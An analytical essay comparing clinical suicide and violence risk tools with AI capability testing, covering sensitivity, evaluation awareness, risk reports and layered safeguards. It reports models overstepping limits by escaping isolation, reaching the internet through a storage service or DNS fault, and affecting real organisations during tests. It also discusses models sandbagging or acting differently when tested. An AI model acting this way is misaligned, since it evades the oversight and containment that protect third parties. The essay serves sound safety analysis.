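Dangerous capabilities are not always rare among new models, so a capability test doesn't automatically have a high negative predictive value (NPV). Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability in 70% of the models that have it and never gives a false positive. Out of 100 such models, 30 have the ability, and the test finds 21 of them. The other 9 pass, as do the 70 that lack the ability. The chance that a model with a clean result has the ability is therefore 9 out of 79, or 11%.

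For a test with no false positives, if p is the probability before the test and Se the sensitivity, the general formula is:

remaining probability = p × (1 − Se) / (1 − p × Se)

| Sensitivity | Remaining probability if 5% before | If 30% before | If 60% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 11% | 31% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 18% | 43% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 23% | 51% |

In the 30% example, the capability test's NPV is 89%, far below the suicide tool's 99.7%. But a negative result on the capability test is more informative, because its negative likelihood ratio is lower (0.30 compared with 0.54). Choosing between the tests by NPV would therefore favor the less informative one.

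The developer would need a test with a sensitivity of about 98% to bring the probability from 30% to below 1%. It could also run a second test. If the second test also had a sensitivity of 70% and its misses were unrelated to those of the first, two negative results would leave a probability of 3.7%. But if both tests miss the ability for the same reason, such as a weak set of tools, the probability stays at 11%.

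Developers rarely know the sensitivity of their tests. They could estimate it by training copies of a model to have a harmless ability that they normally don't display, then checking whether testers who haven't been told about it can find it. If the testers find it in 7 copies out of 10, that is some evidence for a sensitivity of 70%. The estimate would be rough, since a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

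### How the test budget and later tools affect the result

The sensitivity of a capability test depends largely on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong software or too little time, and the result looks the same in each case.

A negative result can depend heavily on the test's time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on a browser, so testers with a limit of one day would have recorded a failure. In the AI Security Institute's test, the fastest of Astra's 12 successful break-ins took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes in 12 attempts. A reader could then have correctly calculated that the success rate within five hours was probably below about 22%, but would have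 badly underestimated the model by using that figure to judge what it could do by the end of the day.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, there is a 60% chance that ten independent attempts will all fail. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

The institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, is a real example, though it concerns what a model does rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If runs are independent and this rate holds, a tester who made only five would have had a 31% chance of seeing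 no such actions.

A negative result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, just as a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts in January is weak evidence about June. Users may connect the model to new tools, or someone may find a better way to divide a long task among several copies. In the example of 100 models, suppose that later tools give the ability to 7 of the 70 that lacked it. Of the 79 models that passed, 16 now have the ability, so the probability that a model that passed has it rises from 11% to 20%. A rating for a widely used model therefore needs an expiry date or a list of changes that require a new test.

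### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can reduce a test's sensitivity if the model then performs worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It also affects tests of behaviour, because a model may follow the rules in a test and break them elsewhere. Similarly, a patient may conceal suicidal thoughts because an honest answer could lead to hospital admission. A model need not have anything like the patient's fear, since training that rewards certain results in tests could be enough to make it behave differently when tested.

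More runs of the same test can't solve this problem, because if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises the test, every run will have the same error. Testers need tasks that the model can't easily distinguish from real use, or evidence that doesn't depend on its outward behaviour.

In the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models may be better at acting covertly. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but much of it may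 not if it came from awareness.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same difficulty for alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score is therefore a negative result from a test whose sensitivity is unknown.

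### Anthropic's attempts to rule out its AI research threshold

Anthropic's negative conclusions became weaker over 2026 as its models improved. By February, the company was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold. In August, it still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once such tests saturate, a developer has to rely on other evidence, such as how much its researchers' work has sped up.

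In November, METR looked at the same question with access to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Both can be true, because a model can be capable enough that its developer wants a warning and still pose little immediate danger.

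Anthropic declared later that month that the threshold was met, but it based this on a forecast, so the declaration doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July models. Still, the conclusion "not yet over the threshold" didn't last long, so a developer that relied on it would have needed the next safeguards nearly ready.

METR had also reviewed a different part of the August report, on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident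 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A "low" rating that depends on limited capability will stop being valid as models become more capable, whereas one that depends on well-tested safeguards might stay valid longer. The two look identical in a summary, so readers need to know the reason for a low rating as well as the rating itself.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement with the report therefore provides only limited reassurance. Their criticism depends less on access, because a reader can find a gap in an argument without seeing all the data behind it.

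A risk rating can also be wrong because a safeguard is not working. The same blog commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Because of the gap, the absence of alarms during those months is weaker evidence that there was no misuse.

### Searching records for incidents

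Developers also search their records for past failures, and finding none is another negative result. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

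The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that passed. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate the scan's sensitivity precisely. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be the easiest to detect, since earlier searches had already found them. Anthropic could get a better estimate by adding realistic made-up incidents to the records. If it added 100 and the scan found them all, the scan's sensitivity for incidents of that kind would probably be at least 97%.

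### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of rating

At a US Senate hearing in September, METR's president discussed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models undergoing a test, along with wider patterns in the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The break-in was a failure of containment whatever the models' rating, because a model under test should not be able to enter another company's systems. It would also be a failure of rating if OpenAI had concluded beforehand that the models could not carry out such an attack. A High rating in cybersecurity would have been consistent with the break-in, since that level already includes automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI gave that rating to the GPT-5.6 models it released the same month, but at least one model involved in the break-in was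 unreleased, so that rating may not apply to it.

A correct High rating might not have prevented the break-in either, which happened during testing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that stage only for models at the Critical level.

Anthropic's four incidents are easier to classify. All occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards. In the institute's test of Mythos 5, by contrast, staff had deliberately allowed internet access.

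In all these tests, the model affected real organisations before people had finished finding out how capable it was. A hospital faces a similar difficulty with a new patient, and it keeps the patient under observation until the assessment is complete. The equivalent for a developer is to contain a new model as though it had the ability being tested, and to relax the controls only if the evidence is strong enough.

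## Deciding what to do once a patient or model is classified

A hospital can depend less on risk ratings by giving every patient good care, whatever their rating. English guidance on self-harm now takes this approach. AI developers have begun to do something similar with their most capable models, although they still use tiers.

### Care for every patient after self-harm

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised against using risk tools to predict whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. NHS England repeated the advice in its 2025 guidance on suicide prevention. Clinicians instead assess each patient's needs and plan care to meet them, regardless of how the patient scores on a risk questionnaire. For example, someone who took an overdose after losing a job and drinking heavily might need treatment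 for alcohol problems, advice about debt and a follow-up appointment that week.

Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm receive an assessment of their needs and a response to them, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare that has been shown to work. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, is effective for self-harm patients in general, so clinicians don't need a risk rating to offer it. About 16% of these patients harm themselves again within a year, so offering therapy to all of them is much easier to justify than offering it to the whole population.

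NICE based its advice partly on the tools' poor accuracy. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE reviewed only two studies of prediction models. That criticism is fair, but Spittal's much larger review also concluded that models were too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment.

The harder objection is that someone still has to decide who gets scarce care. If a clinic has 10 therapy places and 50 patients who need one, it has to choose among them. Clinicians now make such choices using their own judgement of risk. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that a good model would make the choices more consistent and easier to check, and leave clinicians more time to assess needs.

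Even a perfect estimate of risk would not be enough to decide who should get the ten places, because the patients at highest risk may not benefit most. Suppose therapy would cut one patient's 5% risk by a tenth and another's 2% risk by half. The first patient's risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points and the second's by 1 point, so the second should get the place. Few services could make this calculation today. Kessler and colleagues hope to develop a second model, alongside their risk model, to help match patients to treatments.

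### Saving the most intensive care for patients at highest risk

Each year, American veterans' hospitals admit about 1% of their patients for psychiatric disorders, and this group accounts for nearly 12% of all suicides among the hospitals' patients over the following year. This is a reason to target psychiatric inpatients, and the hospitals require care for all of them. Every hospital has had to appoint a suicide prevention coordinator since 2008, and clinicians later had to write a safety plan with each psychiatric inpatient before discharge. The suicide rate after discharge had been rising and then levelled off, though other changes could have contributed.

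Kessler and colleagues wanted to add intensive case management, in which staff contact patients often, follow up missed appointments and support those who are reluctant to get help. Such programmes have reduced suicides elsewhere. But only about three in 1,000 of these hospital stays are followed by a suicide within a year of discharge, and there are too few trained staff to offer the programme to everyone. The researchers therefore proposed offering it by telephone to the patients with the highest predicted risk.

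The top 5% accounted for 22.4% of the suicides over the next year, and 1.2% of this group died by suicide. If case management prevented a quarter of those deaths (an invented figure), staff would have to support about 330 patients to prevent one suicide, and the programme would prevent 5.6% of all suicides in the year after discharge. A measure for every patient that prevented 6% of suicides would achieve slightly more, and would cost no more in total if it cost at most one-twentieth as much per patient. Hospitals should therefore compare a targeted programme with a modest improvement for everyone, as well as with doing nothing.

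Only a trial can show whether the targeted programme works. It would need about 36,000 high-risk patients, half of whom would get the programme, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicides from 1.2% to 0.9%. The top 5% of admissions in Kessler's data is about 4,900 a year, so recruitment would take more than seven years even if everyone took part. The trial could be smaller if researchers counted suicide attempts instead, but they would have to assume that a programme that prevents attempts also prevents deaths.

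REACH VET, a programme for veterans, refers the highest-scoring 0.1% of patients at each facility to clinicians. To judge its effect, it is fairer to compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who differ little except in whether the programme includes them. Comparing the referred patients with everyone else would make the programme look harmful, because the referred patients were at much higher risk before anyone contacted them.

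### Acting on a rating within a day

Violence on psychiatric wards is a much easier problem for a risk tool. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* (Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 122 studies in which an average of 32% of inpatients were violent. Nurses can use short checklists, such as the Brøset Violence Checklist, to estimate the risk over the next 24 hours. Because nurses are already on the ward, they can respond at once, for instance by talking to the patient or moving him somewhere quieter.

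An earlier review found that these checklists separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than longer instruments such as the HCR-20. NICE advises against risk tools after self-harm but recommends short-term checklists for violence. The two recommendations are consistent because a prediction about tomorrow on a ward where violence is common can be useful even if a prediction about next year is not.

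A ward trial can also be far smaller. If a checklist and the response to it cut the share of violent patients from 32% to 24%, also a reduction of a quarter, a trial of about 1,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial that assigned whole wards would need more patients, since patients on the same ward affect one another.

Trials of standardised risk assessments have had mixed results so far. According to Fazel and colleagues, a 2008 trial by Abderhalden and colleagues found that introducing the assessments reduced later violence, while a trial by Hvidhjelm and colleagues did not find a reduction. These trials test the checklist and the staff's response together. An accurate checklist might not help a ward that has no spare nurses to act on it, and violence might fall on a ward with a mediocre checklist because staff started discussing every patient each morning.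 Hospitals therefore need to know what staff did after a high score, as well as whether violence fell.

### How successful care hides a tool's accuracy

A patient who was going to be violent but calmed down because a nurse stepped in looks like a false alarm in the records. If staff prevent a share e of the violence among flagged patients, the PPV that researchers observe is:

observed PPV = true PPV × (1 − e)

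In this invented example, a tool flags 100 of a hospital's 400 patients. If staff did not intervene, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would be violent. The table shows what researchers would find if staff stopped 30 of those 40 from being violent.

| | No response | Staff prevent 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Violent patients, flagged | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Violent patients, not flagged | 10 of 300 | 10 of 300 |
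| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The tool is equally good in both columns. If staff had prevented 37 of the 40 cases, the flagged patients would have been slightly less violent than the rest, and researchers might have concluded that the tool was worthless.

The problem gets worse if the hospital rebuilds its tool from these records. Because the records show that patients with the old warning signs are seldom violent, the new version would give them lower scores. Staff would then stop stepping in, and the violence would return.

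Fazel and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this effect. They followed 89 inpatients in Oxford through 624 assessments and 93 violent incidents, and recorded ten factors that staff could act on, such as anxiety and impulsivity. Adding these factors to age, sex, diagnosis and type of ward raised the AUC only from 0.75 to 0.77. The researchers suggested that clinical teams had acted on the factors and so weakened their link with violence. They also thought the scores might not have picked up changes in the factors well enough, and a study of this kind can't separate the two explanations.

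Defenders of a bad tool can make the same argument, claiming that the response prevented harm in every false alarm. They need evidence that the response works. For repeat self-harm, Carter and Spittal calculated that treatment could have hidden only one or two percentage points of risk, so treatment can't explain the low PPVs. A hospital could get direct evidence by introducing the response on randomly chosen wards first, while scoring patients on every ward. Researchers could then measure the tool's accuracy on the wards that had not yet introduced the response. Staff may also record more incidents among patients they watch closely, which would make a tool look better than it is.

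A hospital can't ethically withhold care from a suicidal patient to see whether the prediction was right. AI developers can switch off a model's safeguards to test a capability, but they face the same problem as the hospital when they predict harm. If a model rated High in biology is never involved in an attack, the reason may be that the safeguards worked or that nobody would have tried even without them.

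### AI safeguards that don't depend on a tier

The Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of tiers whose safeguards mostly take effect at release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release. During a cybersecurity test, copies of the model that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal service for storing software components. The model also reached the internet through that service.

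OpenAI was already monitoring some of its research, but it focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every use of a model with tools. A ward that observes only its high-risk patients can miss an incident in the same way.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a broader system with four layers: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), limiting what it can reach (isolation), blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. The company relies on different layers at each stage, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

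| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

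Isolation matters most in research because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, and a model in training has not had all the safety training and checks it needs for release. OpenAI now monitors all research and internal use of frontier models, whatever their tier. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, even if the researcher's program has no stop function.

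An incident on 20 September shows why the layers are useful and where they can fail. A model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. Staff were still deciding whether to stop it, so a faster off switch would not have helped much. OpenAI has since made the pause automatic when monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

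Incident reporting also need not depend on a tier. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for raising safety problems. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company investigates failed safeguards even if nobody was harmed. These near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so they could help with the shortage of data described earlier.

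OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from them how many others there were. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as news that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents had escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The state and the company may count incidents differently.

Safeguards for "every model" usually cover every model above some level of capability. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol. NICE's advice similarly covers everyone who has self-harmed, but not the whole population. The developer still needs a cut-off, but can set it low enough that small errors near the Critical threshold matter less.

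As models improve, every new leading model can also end up in the same tier, which makes that tier's safeguards the minimum for all of them. EconoTimes reported that by November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that monitoring a model after release may be a better defence against campaigns to manipulate public opinion than evaluating it before release. This seems sensible, because even an ordinary model can write a misleading post, and the harm may come from thousands of posts by coordinated accounts.

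### What thresholds have achieved

Thresholds help correct a weakness in promising care to everyone. If a hospital promises to meet every patient's needs but sets no deadline or minimum standard, managers can easily put off hiring the staff needed. A threshold gives an AI developer a specific obligation that it must meet before releasing a model.

Anthropic believes that its thresholds worked this way. In February 2026 it reported that the need to comply with ASL-3 had led it to develop, at reasonable cost, increasingly accurate classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. It also credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union.

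This is the company's judgement of its own policy, and we can't know what it would have built without thresholds. But the claim about safeguards is plausible because Anthropic started preparing them before it had a model that might need them. OpenAI's actions provide some independent support, since it extended its monitoring of Astra as soon as it suspected the model might be at the Critical level.

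Anthropic has kept thresholds but changed what happens when a model reaches one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry. Three of the thresholds show how the two differ.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
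| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make a similar argument that covers well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security against theft |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Keep and examine records of all critical AI development, test alignment and research better security | Make an argument that covers leading states and malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive |

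In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously, but in the last it says it can't guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI would be. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is therefore widest where the threshold is meant to give the strongest protection. But the new policy requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it is meeting the recommended standard, which makes the gap visible.

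Those reports are closer to care for everyone. They cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and the company must publish them regularly even if no model has crossed a new threshold. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Otherwise, full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic has voluntarily arranged some reviews, but a developer would learn more from a compulsory review while it is still unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold than after it has decided.

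### Safeguards that cost too much for every model

Most patients can benefit from an assessment of their needs, including those who would never have harmed themselves again. Safeguards on a harmless model have no such benefit, so the money spent on them is wasted. Monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's may be acceptable for a model that can break into companies' networks, but it makes little sense for a small model that can barely write working code.

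The most demanding safeguards are even harder to apply to everything. Even for Astra, OpenAI could not meet its strictest security standard everywhere at once, and many jobs were still on hold in mid-August. The highest level of security is designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. According to a RAND report cited by Anthropic, this level is "currently not possible", and developers will probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Developers can't make such security a baseline, so they have to decide which models need it first.

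Developers have reason to ration burdensome safeguards, just as hospitals have reason to ration intensive case management. A developer can give every frontier model the safeguards whose burden is small relative to the harm they might prevent, and use capability ratings to decide which models also get the more burdensome ones. Models with low ratings should still keep the basic safeguards.

The developer can also match access to each user's needs. OpenAI offers stronger cyber abilities to vetted defenders through Daybreak, and Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, to vetted researchers. This resembles an assessment of needs more than a risk tier, because the user must show a good reason for access. The vetting can still go wrong, and an honest researcher without the right institution behind her may find it harder to qualify than a dishonest one with good credentials.

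### Models whose weights are public

Many baseline safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. The developer can't monitor that use, block requests, ban accounts or stop the model when something goes wrong. Of OpenAI's four layers, only the behaviour trained into the model would remain, and users could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

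If a hospital doubts a patient's low-risk rating, it can still discharge the patient and reduce the danger by phoning the next day. A developer that releases a model's weights has no similar way to reduce the danger afterwards, so it depends much more on its capability tests than one that keeps control of its model, and a false negative can do lasting damage. The developer therefore has good reason to test for longer, use a lower cut-off and release the model to a limited group first. Others may still reduce the harm by improving defences such as software security and screening of DNA orders, but the developer can't count on them to do so in time.

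Safeguards also protect the public less if another company releases a comparable model without them, because someone OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. Good care at a psychiatric hospital, by contrast, helps that hospital's patients even if another hospital treats people badly.

### Competition between developers

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations. Its argument against pausing alone has some merit, because less careful companies might then set the pace of development and Anthropic might lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. But every company can justify continuing in the same way, and together they may take a risk that none of them would choose alone.

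To deal with this, the policy makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety measures or delay until it can.

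Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. That makes the argument harder to use casually, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

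The gap could soon matter in practice. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, and Anthropic declared that threshold met in November.

OpenAI has said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and will argue for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Such standards would let a careful company add expensive safeguards without falling behind, but only if its competitors follow them too, and a company can't easily check what happens inside a competitor's research systems. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Governments could give these bodies legal powers, and standards organisations or auditors could start sooner with companies that agree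 to take part.
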